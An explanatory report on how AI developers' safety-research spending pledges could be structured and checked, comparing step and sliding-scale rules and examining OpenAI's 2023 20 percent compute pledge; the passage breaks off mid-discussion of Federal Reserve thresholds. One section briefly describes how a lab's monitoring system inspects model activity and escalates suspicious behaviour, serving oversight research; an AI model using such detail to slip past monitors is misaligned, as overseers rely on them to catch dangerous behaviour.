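# Step and sliding-scale AI safety commitments: how clear they are and how outsiders could check them

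## What do step and sliding-scale safety commitments promise?

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will manage their models' dangers. Most concern precautions, such as tests before release, security around a model's files, or conditions for stopping work. Some instead promise that a certain share of the developer's research effort will go to safety, which covers work on making models follow human intentions, monitoring them, and limiting the damage when they misbehave. That share can stay fixed, as in OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, or it can grow as the models become more capable.

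A growing share can take two basic forms. Under a step commitment, the share jumps from one level to another when some measure of capability crosses a stated threshold. Under a sliding-scale commitment, the share changes continuously with the measure, according to a published formula. Supporters of thresholds usually argue that a company can announce them in a sentence and an auditor can enforce them without much argument. Supporters of formulas argue that they spread the incentives out and avoid sudden jumps in what the company owes. Either kind of promise is worth little unless outsiders can tell whether the company kept it.

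### Why tie the share to capability?

A developer that wanted more safety research used to need more safety researchers. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with limited supervision, have reduced that need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 days for every day of human labor, counting eight hours of running time as a day. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. According to Anthropic's figures, in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people supervising.

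A lab can redirect this labor to another subject by changing its instructions, and some evidence suggests it would be useful there. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites an open-ended project on an unsolved AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent. Two human researchers who worked for a similar time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent.

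Companies can also quickly reallocate compute, the computing power that agents and experiments run on. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of that reduction. For comparison, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic first shifted dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and then began moving more than 100 others. The reorganization included senior team leaders.

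The OpenAI episode is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the compute went to other models and not necessarily to safety. OpenAI itself thinks a lab will find other research uses for compute that comes under new restrictions. This favors promising safety a share of compute, because a restriction rules out some uses without directing the compute to safety. Human input is also a bottleneck. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. A lab could triple its safety compute in a week and still lack people with enough good safety questions to use it on.

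The main reason to link the safety share to capability rather than to dates is that nobody knows how fast capability will advance. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A schedule of dates based on the earlier pace would raise the safety share late.

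It is less clear that the share should rise at all, since a fixed share of growing compute is already a growing amount. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab whose compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent for safety provides twice as much compute after half a year. Gan also finds a reason to devote compute to safety early, because safety knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger at every later stage. In Gan's model, when the extra safety compute is taken from customer use, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls over time, which is nearly the opposite of a rising schedule.

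The result has an exception: the ratio need not fall if safety research becomes more productive fast enough. The case for a rising share mostly depends on this exception. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on roughly that assumption when it argues that time is most valuable late in the process, because smarter AI systems can then help with alignment (getting models to hold the goals people intend) and governance. Gan's numbers come from a scenario built on judgments about risk, so they can't show how productive AI safety researchers will be. Someone who expects little from those researchers should prefer a high flat share now to a schedule that climbs later.

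### What is a safety share a share of?

The safety share is the fraction of a developer's research resources that goes to safety research. The resources may be compute, staff time or AI agents' work. To make this share measurable, a commitment must define what counts as safety research (the numerator), the total it is a fraction of (the denominator) and the period over which to measure both.

Safety's share of a lab's compute can nearly double depending on whether it is measured against all compute or only research compute, which is the computing used to develop and study models rather than serve customers. Gan's starting allocation gives 50 percent of a lab's compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety therefore gets 5 percent of all compute but 5 parts in 55, or about 9 percent, of research compute. If the lab then relabels 20 of its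 50 points of capability research as product work, safety's share of research compute rises to 5 parts in 35, or about 14 percent, even though the lab does no more safety research.

The numerator is harder, because the boundary of safety research is vague. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic devotes between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources, depending on the task, to safety monitoring. Monitoring agents while they work is part of using them, and a lab could do a great deal of it without learning anything new about safety, so the figure isn't a clear measure of safety research. The words "depending on the task" also suggest that the percentages may be shares of the compute used for each kind of task, not of the company's total.

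Capability spillover is the extent to which work that counts as safety research also makes models more capable. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with general progress in AI. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's preferences, which was key to the early AI assistants. A lab could in good faith classify such work as either safety or capabilities research.

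Whether a lab has kept its promise can depend on the period over which the share is measured. Suppose a lab uses the same amount of research compute each month and promises 10 percent of it for safety. It gives safety nothing in January and February, then 30 percent in March. The lab has met its promise exactly if the share is measured quarterly, but has broken it twice if the share is measured monthly.

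Much of what companies have offered specifies no amount. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI's risks. The commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, call for "sufficient resources" to carry them out. Either phrase could describe 3 percent of a company's resources or 40 percent.

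### One lab under three rules

The designs are easier to compare using an imaginary lab that has 100,000 units of research compute each quarter. Its safety share, s(x), is the percentage of that compute it must devote to safety. The share depends on a measured quantity called the signal, x, which here is the score of the lab's most capable model on a capability index. (The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score.) The score at the start of each quarter sets the share for the whole quarter.

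Under the step rule, the lab owes 10 percent below an index of 180 and 30 percent from 180 upward:

s(x) = 10 if x < 180, and 30 if x ≥ 180

Under the sliding scale, it owes 10 percent up to 170, then one more percentage point for each index point, until the share reaches 30 percent at 190:

s(x) = min(30, max(10, x − 160))

A staircase approximates the sliding scale with several small steps. The lab owes 10 percent below 175, then 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent from 175, 180, 185 and 190. With ⌊ ⌋ meaning "round down to a whole number":

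s(x) = min(30, max(10, 10 + 5 × ⌊(x − 170) / 5⌋))

At four scores, the lab's obligations come out as follows, with units of compute per quarter in brackets.

| Index score | Step | Sliding scale | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 10% (10,000) | 12% (12,000) | 10% (10,000) |
| 178 | 10% (10,000) | 18% (18,000) | 15% (15,000) |
| 181 | 30% (30,000) | 21% (21,000) | 20% (20,000) |
| 192 | 30% (30,000) | 30% (30,000) | 30% (30,000) |

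The rules differ most in the middle. When the score rises from 178 to 181, the lab owes 20,000 more units under the step rule, 5,000 more under the staircase and 3,000 more under the sliding scale. The step rule has a cliff edge at 180, meaning that a tiny change in the score there causes a large change in what the lab owes. A lab at 179.9 owes 10,000 units, while a lab at 180 owes 30,000. The staircase has four smaller cliff edges of 5,000 units each, and the sliding scale has none.

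Averaged evenly over scores from 170 to 190, the step rule and the sliding scale both require 20 percent, while the staircase requires 17.5 percent because it catches up with the scale only at each threshold. So if the staircase looks less burdensome for the lab, or less protective for everyone else, part of the reason is that it requires less safety research overall. Lowering each of its thresholds by 2.5 points would bring its average up to 20 percent.

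### What would an outsider have to check?

Any outside check of such a promise comes down to three questions:

1. Where does the signal stand?
2. What share does the rule then require?
3. What share did the lab deliver?

Suppose the lab's score is 181 and the lab spent 18,000 units on safety research last quarter. It is short by 12,000 units under the step rule, 3,000 under the sliding scale and 2,000 under the staircase. If the score had been 178, 18,000 units would have satisfied all three rules.

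The designs differ in how precisely an assessor has to know the signal. The step rule only requires knowing which side of 180 the lab is on, whereas the sliding scale requires an actual score. Once the score is settled, the assessor can calculate the required share, provided the company has published the rule in full. But every rule also requires the figure of 18,000 units, and establishing it takes the same work each time. Someone has to see how the lab used its research compute, decide which of that use was safety research, and add it up.

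People often confuse a commitment's legibility with its verifiability. Legibility is how easily an outsider can tell from the text what the developer must do and when. Verifiability is how reliably an outsider can establish that the developer did it. The commitment "thirty percent from index 180" is very legible but may be impossible to verify.

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Both measures are easy to understand. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The 14-day rule also exempts alignment, security and safety work, and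 Anthropic itself decides what counts as that and what counts as capability work. The objection seems right about the 14-day rule but is somewhat overstated about the delay, as the post partly concedes, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

An auditor with complete access to a company's records could calculate its safety share exactly and still be unable to tell whether the resources were "sufficient", because the promise gives no number. When a promise does give a number, the main obstacle to checking it may be lack of access. Anthropic has said that it will take in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Their presence could make the 14-day rule much easier to verify without any change to its wording.

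### Has any developer published such a schedule?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have publicly committed to raising its safety share as capability rises, either by steps or by formula. A company may have an internal rule of this kind, or an obscure public one. But the case for either design currently rests on proposals, on models such as Gan's, and on rules that resemble a safety-share schedule in some respects.

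The closest company practice is the if-then commitment, which promises that "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies of this sort. Developers commit to tighten security around a model's files and add deployment safeguards as the model approaches dangerous capability thresholds, and to halt development if these measures prove insufficient. This is a step design, but the steps increase protection around a particular model and don't determine how much safety research the company does. The steps can also change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped a binary trigger for stopping training in favor of more flexible responses.

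Proposals for regulation come closer. The Institute for Progress proposes that policymakers set thresholds for risky automated research and encourage any lab that exceeds one to move compute and talent toward safety or toward spreading the benefits of existing AI. It doesn't specify how much to move. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute that the government would adjust using capability measurements, but it gives no formula for adjusting them. In his November essay, Amodei proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggested no values for the thresholds and presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

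The clearest schedule that an AI developer has announced concerns money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes a charitable fund that will start with 5 percent of Anthropic's shares and receive another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. This is a step commitment that depends on the company's value, but its thresholds are ambiguous. If each step is half of the baseline, the first two thresholds fall at 1.5 and 2 times the baseline. If the increases compound, they fall at 1.5 and 2.25 times. At 2.1 times the baseline, the fund would have received 9 percent of the shares on the first reading and 7 percent on the second. Anthropic has said that it will give details of the valuation thresholds in the coming months. It has not yet disclosed the baseline, and each addition is at the board's discretion.

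## What became of the percentages AI developers have promised?

The best-known promise of this kind was a flat percentage with no schedule. In the blog post *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It hoped to solve the core technical challenges in the same four years. It also set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

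OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. It could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. One source said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

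Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The sources also disagreed about when the shortfall began. Five said that access to compute got worse after OpenAI's board briefly ousted its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said that the team had been short from the start. But they agreed that there was a shortfall, and Leike partly backed them up, writing publicly after he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is good evidence about how much compute the team received, but weaker evidence about how much the whole company used on the problem, because people close to one team may not know what other teams used.

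### OpenAI's answer

In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if not, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was upholding the promise, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) describes as 20 percent of computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024) reports that Altman also promised on social media "at least 20%" for company-wide safety efforts. Neither gave a figure for the compute safety work had received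 so far.

The senators left out "secured to date" when they restated the promise, which changed it from a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023 to a share of whatever it has now. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general. Kwon's letter kept the reference to compute already secured but accepted the broader purpose.

### Four readings of the 20 percent

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. When compute is growing, these readings soon give safety very different amounts. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total compute then doubles each year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. The table shows the share of each year's compute that safety would get, with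 units in brackets. The first row is the promise as the senators worded it.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20% (20) | 20% (40) | 20% (80) | 20% (160) | 300 |
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20% (20) | 10% (20) | 5% (20) | 2.5% (20) | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 compute, every year | 5% (5) | 2.5% (5) | 1.25% (5) | 0.6% (5) | 20 |
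| 1% of the 2023 compute for three years, then 17% | 1% (1) | 0.5% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 2.1% (17) | 20 |

OpenAI would use 1,500 units over the four years, so safety's overall share would be 20 percent in the first row, 5.3 percent in the second and 1.3 percent in the last two.

Doubling is a cautious assumption. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's compute drew 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which is 6.7 percent of the 2024 figure and 2.1 percent of the 2025 figure. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the share of computing power would have fallen faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the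 20 percent fell to 5 percent after one year and 1.25 percent after two. OpenAI has since committed to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If its power capacity also triples, 0.04 gigawatts will be about 0.7 percent of the total at the end of this year.

These percentages depend on what "secured" meant. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it covered all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus all it had ordered, so the 2023 power figure may be the wrong base. If OpenAI had as much compute on order as it was already using, the promise was twice as large as the second row of the table suggests, and safety's share would start to fall a year later. The announcement didn't give the total, so outsiders could not convert the percentage into an amount of compute.

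The interviewer also raised the problem of the shrinking share. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, which it would much more than triple, and not with the company's spending on capabilities. His comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether alignment research was growing. But it doesn't address the worry that safety will fall behind capabilities, which is the usual reason for asking for a share.

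Saving most of the compute for the end could also have been sensible. Leike said in the same interview that no alignment method was yet ready to be run at scale. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher and then run it with a lot of compute. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he described such systems doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. A team with that plan needs far more compute in its fourth year than in its first. But it needs to know it will get that compute, and the Superalignment team couldn't get enough for the experiments it already wanted to run. The four years end in July 2027, so on this reading nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken its promise.

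### How both accounts could be true

Suppose a company with 100 units of compute gives 3 to a team working on superintelligence, 7 to making its current products follow instructions, and 10 to detecting misuse. The team's members can truthfully say they got 3 percent, while the company can truthfully say it spent 20 percent on safety. An outsider who knew every figure would still have to decide which percentage the promise referred to.

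The team's shortfall doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. In its original announcement, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike, who had no reason to play down the team's claim to the compute, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". But in the announcement OpenAI also described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and other risks. Counting those efforts toward the 20 percent, as the phrase "safety efforts across the company" seems to allow, would make the promise much easier to keep.

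OpenAI probably did not do what most readers in 2023 thought it had promised, at least in the first year. Outsiders cannot tell whether it broke its literal promise, because OpenAI has not published what work it counted, how much compute that work used, or when the rest was due.

### A 20 percent that isn't a research share

Another 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that the company's new monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the compute used to run a model) that it monitors. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement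 learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For Astra, the more capable model with the dangerous hacking ability, OpenAI requires it whenever the model uses tools.

This percentage is an operating overhead. If a lab runs 300 units of inference under such a system, monitoring uses another 60 units. Monitoring falls to 20 units if the lab cuts the covered work to 100, and rises to 120 if the covered work grows to 600. Growth can't erode the percentage as it eroded the 2023 pledge, because the base is current activity. But the base includes only the activity covered, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute that is. If the system covers inference equal to a tenth of the company's compute, the overhead equals 2 percent of the total,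 compared with 10 percent if it covers half.

A higher overhead is also not necessarily better. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads, and cutting it from 20 percent to 5 without missing more bad behavior would be an improvement. If the share devoted to safety research fell from 20 percent to 5, however, the company would be doing much less of that research than it could. The same caution about overhead applies to Anthropic's monitoring figure.

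A loosely worded pledge could blur this distinction. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity was 0.04 gigawatts. Monitoring with an overhead of 20 percent would use the same amount if it covered 0.2 gigawatts of inference, about a tenth of the company's 2025 capacity. If monitoring counted as safety work, OpenAI could meet its 2023 pledge without doing any of the research it had described, even on the more generous reading of 20 percent every year.

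### The call for a third

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues have asked for a larger fixed share. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), they call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that AI safety is badly neglected, citing estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern it, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. Because the third is a share of the current budget, it grows as the budget grows. Applied to compute in the doubling example, it would provide 500 units over four years, compared with 80 under the more generous reading of OpenAI's wording.

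The proposal is for a share of money, however, and a third of the money need not buy a third of the compute. A lab with a research budget of $300 million might spend $100 million on safety ($80 million on salaries and $20 million on compute) and $200 million on capabilities ($40 million on salaries and $160 million on compute). Safety would then get a third of the budget and two-thirds of the salaries, but only 11 percent of the compute. As AI agents take over more of the research, the share of compute will become a better measure of how much safety work gets done.

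The proposal's scope is also wide. Its list of research problems includes overseeing capable models, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, integrating the values of many populations, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. A company could spend nearly all of its third on any one of these. That breadth is fine in a general appeal for more effort, but an auditor would need a narrower definition. The text also describes one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is true only if a good part of the budget counts as neither safety nor capabilities.

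Bengio and colleagues don't make the one-third share depend on capability, although elsewhere in the same article they want regulation to tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. Gan's model gives some support to keeping the share constant. In it, a regulator must commit to a constant rule before learning how well safety research works. Among the rules and technologies Gan tested, this regulator loses little compared with one who knew in advance, except when safety work also advances capability, because that spillover changes how much is given up by devoting a given share to safety.

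### What a flat percentage needs

OpenAI's pledge would have been far easier to check if it had read something like "In every quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, at least 20 percent of the computing we use for research will go to aligning systems smarter than people." That wording specifies the denominator and the period, and shows that the amount grows with the company. If OpenAI meant the smaller promise, it could have been just as clear by naming a number of chip-hours per year. A percentage of a past total is a fixed amount, and stating it as a percentage makes it easy to misread.

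The sentence would still need some supporting rules:

- A list of the work that counts, including whether monitoring and the safety of current products are on it.
- A common unit for chips of different speeds, since an hour on an old chip does much less than an hour on a new one.
- A rule for unused compute. If the safety team can't use its full share this quarter, the company either owes it the difference later or doesn't.
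- A published figure, every quarter, for the compute delivered.

The promise also has to bind whoever allocates the chips. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. A safety share that depends on one executive's influence can disappear when they leave, even if the public promise remains in place. If the developer reserved the compute before dividing up the quarterly budget, the team wouldn't have to argue for it each time.

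None of this involves a threshold or a formula, and getting it wrong can matter more than the choice between the two. The imaginary lab's step rule triples the safety share, from 10 percent to 30, while the readings that OpenAI's wording allows in the doubling example differ by a factor of four.

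## Why are thresholds thought easier to announce and enforce than formulas?

Supporters of thresholds first argue that an outsider needs to know very little to apply one. The imaginary lab could announce its step rule in one sentence: "In any quarter that starts with our best model at 180 or above, 30 percent of our research compute will go to safety." An employee or a journalist would only need to know whether the index has reached 180 to work out what the lab owes.

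A lab also reaches 180 on a particular day, which gives people an occasion to ask what it has changed. Under the sliding scale, the obligation rises gradually and no quarter stands out. Under the step rule, a lab that still spends 10 percent at 181 is 20 percentage points short, and the safety teams waiting for three times as much compute will probably notice. A lab on the sliding scale that ignores a rise from 180 to 181 is only one point short.

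Thresholds are also thought easier for rival labs to agree on. Economists call an option a focal point when people tend to settle on it without much discussion because it stands out. "Thirty percent from 180" could be one for several labs, while with a formula they would also have to negotiate the slope. This seems the weakest part of the case for thresholds, because a lab at 179 would still prefer a threshold of 185, and the labs would have to agree on the percentages either way.

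The sliding scale also fits in a sentence: "Our safety share will be our best model's index score minus 160, but never below 10 percent or above 30." Anyone who knows the score can do the subtraction, so the two rules are almost equally easy to announce. A breach of the threshold rule is easier to notice, but only if the public knows that the score has crossed the threshold. If the lab hasn't released its best model, it may be the only one that knows the score has passed 180.

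### The argument for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, made the fullest version of this case in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. His version concerns precautions, not research budgets. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions has to wait.

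Karnofsky thinks such a promise can attract people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects the capability soon can also expect real precautions soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive is agreeing to little more than some testing. The promise also gives test designers a definite capability to test for and lets a company plan which safeguards it will need and when. On enforcement, he notes that some companies' policies involve the board or the wider staff in key decisions. When more people are involved, someone is more likely to notice a breach.

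Karnofsky's example is a short sentence, but he has to specify who counts as a novice (someone college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise) and what chance of success counts as substantial (for instance, more than 10 percent). Even then, nobody can test for the capability directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices make and release a weapon. Evaluators mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes hasn't necessarily reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the precautions begin when tests show the capability may be near. The "public event" may then be a company's announcement that it can no longer rule the capability out.

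He also acknowledges that the science of testing is young and that it will probably never be possible to rule out dangerous capabilities completely. He doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he wants regulation to replace them eventually. In the meantime, he accepts escape clauses that let a developer drop its commitment if a less careful rival is close to overtaking it. He thinks if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents.

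Part of Karnofsky's argument doesn't apply to a safety share. Once a model can help a novice build a weapon, there is an obvious reason to guard it more closely. No similar change occurs at an index of 180 to justify a share of 30 percent there but only 10 percent at 179. The lab's threshold is easy to state but hard to justify, which matters when someone at the lab proposes moving it.

### Easy to measure or worth measuring

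A threshold is hard to enforce if its signal is hard to measure, and the signals that are easiest to measure tend to be the weakest indicators of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds for three quantities.

- **Training compute** is easy to measure, and a company can forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, as the EU's AI Act does when it sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
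- **Capability** is a better guide to risk and harder to measure, though still much easier than risk itself.
- **Risk** is what people actually care about. A risk threshold might say that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. But estimates of such chances are still highly unreliable.

Other industries use risk thresholds. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a plane from continuing safely to one per billion flight hours. There are few past AI incidents from which to estimate such a number. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the latter. They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. That is sensible given the uncertainty,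 but an auditor can't do much with a threshold that is only one consideration among several.

One argument for thresholds is that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable. This is a good argument for committing early, but it applies equally to a published formula.

They also describe a common hybrid, in which an industry sets two risk thresholds. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For British nuclear plants, the upper threshold is a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for a member of the public, and the lower is one in a million. So regulators with long experience of thresholds have not relied on a single one. The duty between the thresholds is less clear than a formula would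 be, and critics call it vague because "grossly disproportionate" leaves plenty of room for dispute.

### A formula is a rule too

Legal theorists call a vague duty, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a standard. Someone has to settle its exact content after the fact, while a rule, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour", settles it beforehand. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance, and that standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. It adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

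The promise of "sufficient resources" that companies made in Seoul is a standard. The step rule and the sliding scale are both rules. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate matter from when the law gets its content, so there are four combinations:

| | Content settled in advance (rule) | Content settled afterwards (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail | "30 percent from an index of 180, and 10 percent below it" | "Sufficient resources for safety" |
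| More detail | "The index score minus 160, but between 10 and 30 percent" | "Resources that a panel finds proportionate to the model's capabilities, its uses and the state of safety research" |

Thresholds and formulas are both rules, in the left-hand column of this table, and the only legal difference between them is the amount of detail. Much of the praise for thresholds comes from comparing the top left cell with the top right, which shows a real advantage of rules in general, one that formulas share.

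*A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995) starts from the premise that complex rules control behavior better but are harder to understand and apply, so some people won't bother to learn them. That is a serious problem for a tax code that millions of people must follow, but a minor one for a handful of AI companies with legal departments. Employees, journalists and the public might still lose track of a complicated schedule, and supporters of thresholds expect these groups to notice a breach.

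But the sliding scale isn't very complicated. It contains four numbers (a floor of 10, a ceiling of 30, a starting point of 170 and a slope of one), one more than the step rule (10, 30 and 180). The staircase that approximates the sliding scale contains nine (four thresholds and five shares). Epstein's *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* defends traditional rules of thumb against administrative expertise, and it counts simple proration formulas, which divide something in proportion, among the good simple rules.

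More complexity also doesn't mean more doubt about what a commitment requires. *Complexity and Simplicity in Law*, a review essay, argues for distinguishing complexity from uncertainty. A promise of "sufficient resources" is simple, but nobody knows what it requires. The sliding scale is more complex because it uses a formula, but that formula gives one answer for each score.

Measuring is harder under the sliding scale, because it needs an actual score every quarter and any dispute about a point or two changes what the lab owes. For a lab at 150 or 210, neither rule needs much precision. A lab at 179 would argue over the last point under either rule, but it would have far more to gain under the step rule.

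### Lessons from bank capital

The best-known defense of simple regulation is *The dog and the frisbee*, by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). They note that catching a frisbee is a hard physics problem, yet dogs manage it by running at whatever speed keeps their angle of gaze roughly constant. They argue that regulators should also rely on simple rules. Policy can respond to small changes in risk when the risks are well understood, but otherwise it may do better to respond only to large ones, because finely tuned rules tend to fit chance patterns in past data.

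Their evidence comes from about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government help. International rules measured a bank's capital against its risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more. For a large bank, the calculation could involve thousands or millions of estimated parameters. The resulting ratio did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived. The leverage ratio, which simply divides capital by total assets, was significantly lower at the failing banks, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

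Haldane and Madouros found the reverse among about 8,500 US banks, most of them small, where risk-weighted capital predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. One explanation they offer is that detailed rules work better where risks are easier to estimate. Another is that US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy assets whose added risk the ratio didn't measure.

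The speech's line about thunderstorms favors coarse schedules, since nobody has good data on how much safety research a given capability requires. The rest of the speech gives thresholds less support. A minimum leverage ratio is a continuous formula. At 3 percent, a bank with $100 billion in assets needs $3 billion of capital, and each further billion in assets requires another $30 million. The dog's rule is also continuous, because the dog adjusts its speed all the way to the catch. The calculation that did badly at the large banks had too many estimated quantities in it, whereas the sliding scale's four numbers are chosen rather than estimated.

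A safety-share schedule relies on estimates in its signal, the capability index, because somebody has to decide which tests the index includes and how to weight them. Requiring a safety share of 30 percent once the index reaches 180 is therefore a simple rule about a complicated number, like a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. A sliding scale based on the same index depends on the same complicated number.

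Bank regulation also shows how simple rules can become complicated. The first international agreement, Basel I in 1988, ran to 30 pages and sorted assets into categories with just five risk weights. Critics then objected that banks could shift risk into categories with lower weights, according to a Bank of England speech published in 2013 by the BIS, an organization owned by central banks. Regulators responded by adding detail, and Basel II ran to 347 pages and Basel III to 616. Labs may likewise have reason to stay just below a threshold, and a safety-share rule could start as one clear step and acquire exceptions each time a lab finds a way around it.

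### Two unemployment thresholds

Central banks have tried announcing thresholds for their own future conduct, which is close to what an AI developer would do. On December 12, 2012, the Federal Reserve (2012) announced that it expected to keep its interest rate between 0 and 0.25 percent "at least as long as" US unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, provided that its forecast of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 percent and the public's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. It also said it would consider other information.

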